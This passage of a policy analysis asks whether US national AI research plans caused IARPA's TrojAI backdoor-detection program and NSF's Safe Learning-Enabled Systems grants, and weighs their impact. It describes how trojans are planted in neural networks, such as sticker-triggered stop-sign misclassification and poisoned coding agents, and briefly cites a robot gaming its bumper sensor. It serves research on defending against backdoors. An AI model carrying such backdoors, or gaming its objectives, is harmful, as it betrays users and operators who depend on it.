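A program may also match a plan's subject, but if the plan is broad, this is weak evidence that the plan caused the program. If 90% of the AI safety programs an agency might start on its own would fit the plan, a fit is only 1.1 times as likely when the plan was the cause, since a program it caused would certainly fit. A fit would therefore raise an initial 50% chance that the plan was the cause to about 53%. If the plan were so specific that only 1% of independent programs would fit, the chance would rise to 99%.

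### The order of events

| Date | National plans | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2016 | First strategic plan | |
| August 2018 | White House orders an update | |
| December 2018 | | IARPA posts drafts of TrojAI and its sister program SAILS |
| February 2019 | Executive order makes AI a research priority | DARPA, the military's research agency, announces GARD; IARPA meets possible TrojAI applicants |
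| May 2019 | | Formal TrojAI announcement |
| June 2019 | First update of the plan | |
| Early 2022 | | Talks on the NSF program probably begin |
| February 2023 | | NSF's call for proposals |
| May 2023 | Second update of the plan | First NSF deadline |
| July 2024 | Progress report lists both programs | |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | |
| 2026 | | AI Forge |

The 2016 plan came 26 months before IARPA's draft, so it could have been a cause of TrojAI. The 2019 update came six months after the draft, too late to have prompted it. NSF posted the call for its program on February 27, 2023, after both of these plans but about three months before the second update.

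Publication dates can mislead because officials discuss a plan long before they publish it. The White House ordered the first update four months before IARPA posted its draft, and agencies reviewed their own AI research for the update. IARPA's staff could have known what the update would contain, or the update's writers could have learned about TrojAI from IARPA. The texts of the plans give some idea of which is more likely.

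### What the 2016 plan covered

An interagency task force wrote the first plan at the request of a White House-led subcommittee, according to the transmittal letter in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). NITRD, the federal computing research program, says the task force's job was to set priorities for federal AI research, especially in areas that industry was unlikely to address. The fourth of the plan's seven strategies was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), the first update, reprints the original text of all seven strategies below the new material.

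The plan's closest passage to TrojAI is one sentence about "adversarial machine learning". It covers attackers who contaminate training data, modify algorithms, or subtly change an object so that a model misidentifies it, for example by wearing a prosthetic to fool facial recognition. It does not mention triggers, dormant behavior, or the inspection of a finished model. The phrase about contaminated data most directly describes general data poisoning, which TrojAI's announcement distinguished from trojans.

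The plan came closer to NSF's program. The task force warned that an AI system may face conditions its designers never considered, in environments with too many possible states to test. It also warned that the goals programmed into a system may differ from the ones its designers intended. The warehouse robot that learned to brush past people without setting off its bumper would be an example. The plan called for better ways to verify that a system meets its specifications and to diagnose and repair malfunctions.

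The plan's section on explainability was about giving reasons to users, such as doctors who have to justify a diagnosis. In its later call, NSF wanted to reverse-engineer models to find behavior that testing would miss. A system can give convincing reasons for its diagnoses and still contain a fault that nobody has looked for, so this part of the call probably had another source.

AI safety research is the most likely source of NSF's program, and it had also influenced the plan. The plan's safety chapter cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how learning systems can cause accidents. The program and the plan could resemble each other because both drew on this research, even if neither influenced the other.

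The plan also left many decisions to others. The task force recommended writing detailed roadmaps to carry it out. In the cover letter to the 2019 update, White House technology official Michael Kratsios wrote that the plan "does not define specific research agendas" for agencies, although it set an expectation for the government's research as a whole.

### TrojAI, SAILS and GARD in the 2019 update

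In the 2019 update, the National Science and Technology Council listed TrojAI in a box about recent agency work, along with SAILS and GARD, two other programs on attacks against AI. The Council wrote that agencies had "initiated efforts supporting Strategy 4" since 2016. This wording shows that the programs were under way and fit the strategy, but not that the strategy prompted them. The box also includes the Department of Transportation's guidance on automated vehicles and a Defense Department commitment to AI safety, so it seems to be a collection of relevant activities.

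SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) was about privacy. A model can retain information about its training data, and an attacker may be able to recover some of it, such as a recognizable face from a facial recognition model. *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (Route Fifty, 2019) reports that IARPA wanted defenses for text, face and voice models. The defenses had to work against attackers who knew everything about a model and against those who knew very little.

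IARPA planned SAILS and TrojAI in much the same way. Both were to last two years and required teams to submit software in containers. SAILS would have four competition rounds of six months each. IARPA posted the two drafts for comment together, according to Digital Watch's *Solutions sought for more secure AI systems*.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced its GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) program in February 2019. GARD aimed to defend models against deceptive inputs, such as a picture with small changes that make a model misidentify it. These attacks need no trojan because they exploit a weakness the model already has.

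The text added in the 2019 update fits these programs better than the 2016 text does. It divides the problem into AI systems that do, learn or reveal the wrong thing.

| Problem in the 2019 update | Kind of attack | Program | In the 2016 passage on attacks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing the wrong thing | Deceptive inputs | GARD | Yes |
| Learning the wrong thing | Data poisoning | TrojAI | Yes |
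| Revealing the wrong thing | Recovering private training data | SAILS | No |

If the three programs had been modeled on the 2016 plan, its passage on attacks should have included the subject of SAILS. The safety chapter covers that subject only in the update, which came out after IARPA had posted its draft. The update's categories may have come from the programs, or from published research, since specialists already knew about all three kinds of attack.

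DARPA's "AI Next" campaign also explains GARD more directly than the plan does. DARPA had announced the campaign in September 2018, and its investments included making machine learning more secure. The National Science and Technology Council listed that campaign, too, as recent agency work.

### The 2023 update and the progress reports

The National Science and Technology Council named neither program in the safety and security chapter of its 2023 update. TrojAI was four years old by then, and NSF's call for proposals was three months old. The update mentions GARD in the chapter on datasets and testing, because GARD had produced a public set of tools for evaluating defenses.

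The omission is surprising for NSF's program because Michael Littman, who directed NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems and spoke publicly for the program, was on the update's writing team. He also co-chaired the working group that coordinated federal AI research. If he had regarded the program as a product of the plan, the safety chapter would have been an obvious place to mention it. But the chapter mentions few programs of any kind, so the omission is only weak evidence that he didn't.

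The 2023 chapter covers harm that an AI system causes (safety) separately from attacks on the system (security). NSF had already drawn a similar line by excluding work on adversaries. The distinction is older than both documents, since the update credits its definitions to a 2021 report on a National Academies workshop.

Federal officials first listed both programs together in July 2024, in the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report*. The report places TrojAI under NIST, which ran its tests "on behalf of IARPA", and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems under NSF. Its summary table covers 21 federal bodies but has no column for IARPA. The TrojAI entry describes detecting whether someone trained a model on "contaminated data", which resembles the 2016 plan but leaves out attackers who edit the weights directly.

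The report describes the work it covers as "a comprehensive response" to the 2023 update. TrojAI cannot have started as a response to that update, because IARPA had announced it more than four years earlier. NSF's call also came before the update. The report's listings therefore show which programs fitted the plan, but not why the agencies started them.

NITRD's earlier *2016–2019 Progress Report* has the same problem. It presents the June 2019 update as the guide to federal research investments, although most of the period the report covers had passed by then. The official summary describes agencies as investing "from their unique mission perspectives, consistent with" the national strategy. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quotes the report as calling the listed activities "responsive to and well-aligned with" the plan. Of those two terms, only "responsive" implies that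 the plan came first and had an effect, because any program on the right subject would be "well-aligned."

### How TrojAI began

The research behind TrojAI appeared after the first plan. In August 2017, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University published an attack called BadNets. They trained a model to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs when the stop signs had a sticker on them. They also found that the trojan could survive when they retrained the model for another task. In the same year, a Purdue University group that later worked on TrojAI showed how to plant a trojan in a finished model without its original training data.

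IARPA's reasons for the program follow this research closely. Its announcement used the same stop sign example, and its draft raised the same concern about retraining. According to FedTech (2019), IARPA noted that intelligence agencies get most of their customized AI by slightly modifying a public model. This gave IARPA a reason to want a detector even without a national plan.

Stacey Dixon, IARPA's director, gave a similar explanation at an intelligence conference in April 2019. In Federal News Network's *IARPA working on ways to protect AI training data from malicious tampering* (2019), she said people were going to rely on AI much more, so the agency wanted to reduce vulnerabilities it already knew about. She described TrojAI and a privacy program, apparently SAILS, and said IARPA was starting programs in areas where "we hadn't seen too much research".

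Kristopher Reese, a later program manager, also pointed to the state of the research, saying in IARPA's article on TrojAI that the threat was greater because research on trojans was still relatively new. Neither he nor Dixon is quoted as mentioning the strategic plan. That is only weak evidence against the plan's influence, since people seldom list every influence on a decision in a short public explanation.

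Jeff Alstott, TrojAI's first program manager, is the person most likely to have shaped it, because IARPA's program managers set the goals and tests. According to SCAI's biography, *Jeff Alstott*, his IARPA portfolio included AI, and he helped lead intelligence working groups on the subject. But no public document seems to credit him or anyone else with the original idea. It is also unclear whether Dixon or her predecessor, Jason Matheny, approved the program.

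Matheny's role makes it harder to separate the agency from the plan. Slides from the HPC User Forum, a high-performance computing conference, list Matheny and Lynne Parker as co-chairs of the task force that wrote the 2016 plan. Parker headed the NSF division that Littman later led. The two agencies behind TrojAI and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had therefore each supplied a leader for the first national plan.

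Matheny could have brought ideas from the plan to IARPA without leaving any citation, or he could just as easily have brought IARPA's existing priorities into the plan. Either way, the plan would not have been an outside instruction that IARPA had to follow.

### How NSF's program began

Dan Hendrycks, the AI safety researcher who announced NSF's call on the Alignment Forum, wrote that it followed "a year of negotiation". That would put the start of the talks in about February 2022, when the 2019 update was still the current plan. He didn't say who took part. NSF and Open Philanthropy must have been involved at some stage, because they had to agree on the money and the funders' access to proposals and reviews.

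Hendrycks also called Open Philanthropy's support essential. NSF paid most of the cost and could presumably have funded some program without that support, though perhaps a smaller one or one on another subject. Hendrycks was thanking a funder, so he had little reason to discuss other causes.

The apparent lack of a third call fits his account but doesn't confirm it. If NSF had considered the program a lasting part of a national strategy, it might have used public money to continue it. But NSF was canceling grants in 2025, and a new call could have been difficult for many reasons.

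In the parts of his interview that Federal News Network published, Littman explained the program without mentioning the funders or the plan. He compared the safety of learning systems to that of bridges and airplanes. Engineers try to stop a bridge from wearing out, whereas a learning system keeps changing as it receives new data, and NSF wanted it to stay safe and improve. Littman also said NSF had "spun up" programs to deal with particular problems in AI and computer security, which suggests that NSF officials saw the initiative as their own.

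In the same interview, he said NSF was trying to "respond to the moment" now that ChatGPT had brought AI to wide attention. If Hendrycks's account is right, ChatGPT can't explain how the program began, because the talks started about nine months before ChatGPT came out. Public interest in chatbots may still have made the program easier to announce and attracted more applicants.

Hendrycks and Littman could both be right. A philanthropy may have offered money and pressed for AI safety, while NSF officials accepted because they already thought the problem was important. The two accounts don't establish who approached whom or who wrote the passage on models' internal logic.

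### People with links to both programs

No one is known to have helped run both TrojAI and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The closest documented link is Alstott, who later became an expert at NSF, where he worked on forecasting technology and improving the returns on research spending.

The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) describes Matheny, IARPA's former director, as the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which started with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, the co-funder of NSF's program. He then led White House policy on technology and national security before moving to the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in July 2022. Alstott also went from IARPA to White House technology posts and then to RAND.

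These careers show that a fairly small group of people moved between the agencies, the White House and policy research, but that doesn't mean they planned the two programs together. If they had, the programs would probably have had more in common, and NSF might not have excluded TrojAI's entire subject. None of the accounts of NSF's negotiations mentions Matheny or Alstott.

### Cause, permission or catalog

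The plans could have caused the programs, given officials permission to start programs they already wanted, or listed the programs after they had begun.

The evidence that the plans led to the programs is stronger than the lack of citations suggests. IARPA's director co-chaired work on a plan that included attacks on training data, and a little over two years later IARPA and DARPA announced three programs on attacks within about three months of one another. The executive order of February 2019 then told agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets from fiscal year 2020 onward, and TrojAI's research began in 2020. The 2019 update added a strategy on partnerships with organizations outside the federal government, and NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was such a partnership.

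Most of this has simpler explanations. The three security programs came soon after researchers published a series of striking attacks, so IARPA and DARPA could have reacted to the same news. The executive order may have protected TrojAI's budget, but IARPA had posted the program's draft two months earlier. NSF was already working with private funders before its talks with Open Philanthropy, since its partnership with Amazon began in 2019.

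A national plan can help officials justify a program even if the idea didn't come from the plan. Suppose an NSF official wants to accept money from a philanthropy concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and a colleague objects that this is a private concern and not a federal one. The official could answer that the national plan had included long-term AI safety since 2016. The plan's section on that subject covers software that rewrites itself, ways to confine a system during testing, and methods for a system to infer what its users value.

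A national plan was probably more useful to NSF than to IARPA as justification for a program. Detecting sabotage in models that intelligence agencies might use is plainly part of IARPA's job, so Alstott would hardly have needed a national plan to defend it. NSF has to choose among many areas of science, and a national plan's support can help one of them get chosen. But no public record shows that anyone at NSF made this argument. Emails or approval memos from 2022 could show whether anyone did.

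The evidence is best for the plans' role as a catalog, because the documents show officials using them to list programs. The 2019 update lists TrojAI as existing work, and the 2024 report lists both programs under a plan that came after them. Such a catalog can help agencies avoid duplicating one another's research, and it lets Congress and the public see what the government is funding. But treating it as a record of what caused the programs would give the plans too much credit.

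### AI Forge, a program that did begin with a plan

AI Forge is an example of a program with clear evidence of a plan's influence. DARPA leads this program of university research on AI for national security with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. The program's 2026 guide for researchers, DARPA's *AI Forge*, traces it to a sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The sentence begins "Launch a technology development program led by DARPA" and names the two partner agencies and three subjects, including AI interpretability.

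| Evidence | TrojAI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plan came first | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | Yes, with a specific instruction |
| The program's documents cite it | No known citation | No known citation | Yes, the guide quotes it |
| It brought money or staff | No clear evidence; IARPA's director had co-chaired the plan | No clear evidence; private funders paid part of the cost | It assigned three agencies to the work |
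| Participants give it as a reason | Not in known accounts; Dixon pointed to a lack of research | Not in known accounts; Hendrycks credited Open Philanthropy | Yes |

The match in subject is also much stronger evidence here. Many possible programs would fit a strategy to ensure the safety and security of AI, but very few would have the lead agency, two partners and three subjects named in the Action Plan's sentence.

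But the plan gave only an outline. To choose the research problems, DARPA and its partners held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. They also talked with people who had written the Action Plan. They intend to revise the research agenda every six months.

The single word "interpretability" in the Action Plan became five research challenges:

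- **Causes inside a model.** Researchers are to find which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress.
- **Failures that develop slowly.** When a system fails after a long series of steps, researchers are to trace the reason without access to its internals.
- **Automatic explanations.** Software is to explain models to different kinds of users, with checks against explanations that sound good but are wrong.
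- **Agents.** Operators should be able to trace how an agent formed a goal, made a plan, used its tools and updated its memory.
- **AI in science.** Researchers are to develop ways of checking scientific results from systems that know more than human experts.

AI Forge's challenge on causes requires more than TrojAI or NSF did. TrojAI's probes, for example, could detect when a known trojan was active, but not which parts of the model produced the planted response. A research team under AI Forge would have to identify those parts and test the explanation, for example by disabling them and checking whether the response stopped.

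The guide doesn't show where the sentence in the Action Plan came from. White House staff may have thought of it, or officials at DARPA or NSF may have proposed a program they already wanted to run. The second possibility would have a precedent, because Matheny and Parker led the 2016 plan while working for agencies it was meant to guide.

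## Has either program changed how AI systems are built, bought or deployed?

TrojAI gave researchers models on which to test backdoor detectors, and outside groups have used them. But no one is known to have rejected or repaired a model in use because of a TrojAI tool. The effects of the NSF grants are harder to judge because many of the projects are recent or still running.

A research program can have at least four kinds of effect, and each needs its own evidence.

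| Effect | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers and citations | Other researchers build on the findings | The number of papers the program paid for |
| Tools and datasets | Outside groups run the software or test on the data | A public download page |
| Standards and guidance | A document tells developers or buyers to use a method from the program | A citation in an overview of the research |
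| Decisions | Someone deploys, repairs or rejects a particular model because of a result | A recommendation that buyers should test their models |

### Counting the papers

In 2025, TrojAI's own program manager, Kristopher Reese, said in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* that the program had had a "massive scientific impact", with "a bit more than 150 publications". IARPA repeated the opening of the article on its website. A year earlier, Reese had told IARPA that the research teams were having an "outsized impact in scientific literature".

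The final report lists 127 publications, three of them not yet published. Both figures could be right, because Reese and colleagues call their list incomplete. For example, it omits BAIT, Purdue's detector for large language models.

Of the 127 titles, 71 mention trojans, backdoors or poisoning. Some of the rest are closely related, such as a paper on detecting "structural malware" in neural networks, while others are about recurrent networks, constrained optimization or turning compiled programs back into readable code. This mix is normal because one university grant often supports people working on several subjects, but it means the total overstates the program's output on trojans.

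More than a dozen of the papers present new attacks, although IARPA's announcement had excluded inventing attacks from the program. These papers can still help defenders by showing what detectors miss, as GRASP did for detectors based on trigger inversion.

The number of papers published is weak evidence that anyone used them; citations are better. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, cites at least two papers on TrojAI's list, and NIST's guidance on attacks against machine learning cites another. So specialists outside the program know its work, but a citation can mean anything from building on a method to mentioning it in passing.

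### Who used the models

Reese also told SIGNAL Media that TrojAI's data "really seems to be a standard" for research on poisoning attacks. Outside researchers have used it. Two detection papers from 2020 that are not on the program's list tested their methods on TrojAI models. *Odyssey* used models from four of the early datasets, and *Cassandra* used models from the first two. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) described TrojAI as a "challenging benchmark" and used it to measure a new detector's accuracy and average time per model.

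These papers show that the datasets were useful for years, but not that they became a standard. Judging that would require knowing what share of new detectors researchers test on them. If 70 of 100 papers in a year used TrojAI models, a researcher who left them out would probably have to explain why, whereas if only 10 did, the datasets would be one option among several.

Reese gave a less clear example of outside use. He said a team from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had used TrojAI data for a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. He described the result as a kind of firewall for reinforcement learning agents. The talk was probably *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024).

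*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024), a related paper from the institute, looked for signs of a trojan in an agent's activations while the agent was running. The abstract describes experiments in Breakout, an Atari game not included in TrojAI's published datasets. The talk may have used TrojAI data as well, or TrojAI's influence may have come through ideas. The paper is about triggers that blend in with what an agent normally sees, and Chace Ashcraft, a member of TrojAI's test team, co-wrote a paper on such triggers in 2021.

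Fewer outsiders took part in TrojAI than its leaders had hoped. Downloading models from finished rounds is a weaker form of participation than entering a round, because the answers are already public. However, *Cassandra* did report leaderboard results.

Besides the 19,264 models in the program's official rounds, the collection includes 28,235 leftovers, according to Reese and colleagues. Some were extras, and others were not accurate enough or had trojans that were too weak. NIST still offered leftover models to the public in August 2026, with a warning that they might be poorly trained. The leftovers could be useful for studying weak trojans, which the official rounds mostly excluded.

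### A place in NIST's guidance

NIST ran TrojAI's tests and also publishes guidance on attacks against machine learning, so that guidance is a likely place to find the program's influence. The section on backdoor defenses in the March 2025 edition (NIST, 2025) does not name TrojAI, but it cites TopoTrigger, the Stony Brook and SRI method, as one of two improvements on Neural Cleanse. The section also appears to draw on two attack papers from TrojAI's list, one on text triggers that preserve a sentence's meaning and one on image triggers that change position.

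The guidance describes TrojAI's two main approaches, trigger inversion (which it calls trigger reconstruction) and model inspection, but does not tell buyers to use either. It also warns that most backdoor defenses were designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern, and that a detector trained on labeled models may need thousands of them.

NIST mentions interpretability and detecting triggers during use as proposed ways to find backdoors in generative AI. It also advises developers to treat a model as an untrusted part of a larger system and limit the damage its outputs can do. A company might, for example, let a model draft payments but require a person to approve them. This protects against some trojans even if no one has found them, and against ordinary errors too.

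TrojAI's research contributed to official guidance, but only as part of an overview of the field. A stronger effect would be a rule requiring agencies to scan models before buying them, with an approved test and a limit on false alarms.

### From a score to a decision

Reese hoped that TrojAI would lead to a commercial "antivirus" for AI models, and that some organization would become an "Underwriters Lab" that certifies them, like the company that tests the safety of electrical appliances and other products. The government could then check models that companies offered to sell it. When he spoke to SIGNAL Media, the research teams had finished their work, but he could not say whether any of them would start a company. He also did not name any agency that had taken over a detector.

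The final report appeared about a year later. Its section on commercial and governmental impact is mainly about possible harms. Reese and colleagues warn that a hidden trojan could cause power outages or deaths on the battlefield, and that growing investment in AI gives criminals more reason to plant one. In that section, they name no model that anyone rejected or repaired because of a TrojAI tool. Elsewhere in the report, they recommend that organizations use a dedicated testing team or a certification body, which suggests that the kind of laboratory Reese had wanted was still missing.

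The lack of a public example is only weak evidence that the intelligence agencies have not used the detectors. An agency that rejected a sabotaged model would have good reason not to announce it, since the attacker would learn what the agency had found. The lack of a known commercial product is stronger evidence that none exists, because a company selling one would want customers to know about it.

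Even a good detector may not change a buyer's decision. Suppose rejecting a model costs a company $1 million in delays, while deploying a trojaned one would cost it $50 million. Rejecting the model makes sense if the chance that it is trojaned is above 2%. Suppose also that one in 1,000 models on the market is trojaned, and that a detector flags 90% of trojaned models and 10% of clean ones. An alarm then raises the chance of a trojan from 0.1% to only 0.9%, so the company should still deploy the model unless it can afford a further check.

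A detector that flagged only 1% of clean models would raise the chance to 8%, and the company should then reject the model. A recovered trigger that reliably changes the model's answers could be enough for the company to decide without these estimates. To influence purchases, TrojAI's successors therefore need fewer false alarms and better evidence for each alarm, as well as higher average scores.

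### Tampering and scanning in 2026

Testers have tried TrojAI's methods at least once on models they did not make themselves. Reese and colleagues write that experiments on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems, and that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild".

That result is reassuring but limited. The passage does not give the number of models or the detectors' error rates. If researchers scanned 1,000 randomly chosen models with a detector that catches 80% of trojans and found none, they could be 95% confident only that no more than about 0.4% of all the models were trojaned. In a repository of a million models, that upper limit would be nearly 4,000. The detectors would also have a higher miss rate for the kinds of trojans they failed to detect in TrojAI's last rounds.

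Most known cases of tampering are simpler than a trojan. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016, and attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. In all three cases, people fed bad data to a system that kept learning after its release. TrojAI's detectors were designed for finished models, so they would have been little help.

Other attackers have put ordinary malware into model files. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 news report of 100 such models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. They also cite reports that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, sabotaged a model's training. Security researchers created PoisonGPT, a tampered language model offered under a misleadingly similar name, as a demonstration.

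Trojans could do more damage now that models do more than label pictures or write text. A trojan in a sign classifier causes a wrong label, but one in a coding agent, which writes software and runs commands, could give an attacker control of the machine the agent works on. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* that a poisoned dataset or a tampered copy of a model could expose coding agents to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. Their warning does not by itself show that such attacks are common.

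Whether buyers now scan models depends partly on what "scan" means. One kind of scan checks a model's files for malware or known software flaws. A model can pass such a scan and still contain a trojan, because a trojan's weights are numbers like all the others in the file. NIST treats this kind of scanning as an extension of ordinary software security, but writes that finding a vulnerability hidden in the model itself requires new approaches.

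It is unclear how many buyers carry out the second kind of scan. Many cannot, because they use models through an online service and never receive the weights, which both weight analysis and ordinary trigger inversion require. These buyers have to rely on the provider's checks or limit what the model can do. TrojAI's methods are best suited to companies and agencies that download open-weight models, sites that distribute them, and developers checking their own models.

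### Early evidence on the NSF grants

The most direct sign of success for the NSF projects would be a machine in regular use whose operators rely on a safety method from the program. Several projects planned tests on small robotic cars, which would show that a method works outside a simulation but would not count as industrial use.

Industrial funding does not show adoption either. The companies that helped pay for the survey of conformal prediction may have been supporting general research or looking for people to hire.

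The second-round grants began only around 2024, and some run until 2027 or 2028. A safety method for a car or a household robot would then need further tests, and perhaps a regulator's approval, before anyone could sell it. Even a successful project might have no product by the end of 2026.

The program may have affected researchers sooner than products, for example by bringing grant holders together with language model researchers at the 2025 workshop. But many grant holders were already working on safe machines, so counting all of them as new AI safety researchers would exaggerate the effect. Comparing their research before and after the grants, and tracking where their students went, would give a better estimate, though a student who started in October 2023 would typically still be working on a doctorate three years later.

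NSF has meanwhile turned to protecting AI systems from attack, a subject that Safe Learning-Enabled Systems excluded. In April 2026, it had the National Academies hold a two-day meeting on research priorities in this area. The agenda in the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) includes sessions on agents and on ways to measure security, such as leaderboards, but mentions neither TrojAI nor Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The agenda therefore provides no evidence that either program shaped the meeting, though the organizers may still have considered them.

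### What would have happened anyway

A fair estimate of a program's effect excludes work researchers would have done without it. Research on trojans was growing before TrojAI's first round, with BadNets in 2017 and Neural Cleanse in 2019. In 2025, NIST described the research on backdoor defenses as "vast" compared with that on other poisoning attacks. TrojAI paid for part of this growth, and other governments paid for some of it too. The Turing Institute's work received money from the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, according to *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* on Bentham's Gaze.

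AI companies also developed their own methods, such as Anthropic's probes and the trigger scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft. Both companies had their own reasons to study the problem, so they would probably have done much of this work without TrojAI.

TrojAI and company research influenced each other. TrojAI's final report cites Anthropic's probes, and the Microsoft team used BAIT as a baseline for its scanner. Having a strong baseline to beat was a modest but real effect on a company's research. If another group would have built a similar detector a year later, TrojAI only made the method available a year sooner.

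The same question applies to the datasets. *Odyssey* used TrojAI's models but also introduced its own, so researchers could create test models without IARPA. The hidden tests would have been harder to replace. A company that sells a detector has little reason to pay for a neutral test that might favor a competitor, and a university group that makes its own test models knows the answers. TrojAI also published the detectors' October 2024 failures, which researchers working alone might not have submitted to a journal.

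Supporters of public research can reply that these programs should not be judged by deployed products. Companies can develop products, but they tend to underinvest in shared tests and in training people who may leave for a competitor. If public programs are meant to fill those gaps, TrojAI's datasets are one of its main results. The program also appears to have trained students, since its publication list includes two single-author technical reports from the University of California, Berkeley, that are probably student theses. Some of the people it trained may later check models for companies or agencies without anyone describing this as a use of TrojAI.

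Useful research can also take a long time to have an effect. Kathleen Fisher managed a DARPA program on provably secure software for military vehicles. According to the National Academies, DARPA named the program a "Game Changer" in 2023, a title for the most influential program from a decade earlier. On that timescale, the time to judge TrojAI's results would be about 2030, and the time to judge those of the NSF grants would be a few years later.

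This defense is reasonable, but supporters could use it to excuse almost any program unless they say what they expect to happen. For TrojAI, a good sign would be a certification body using hidden trojaned models to test commercial scanners. For the NSF grants, it would be a manufacturer building one of their safety methods into a machine and reporting how often it prevents an accident.
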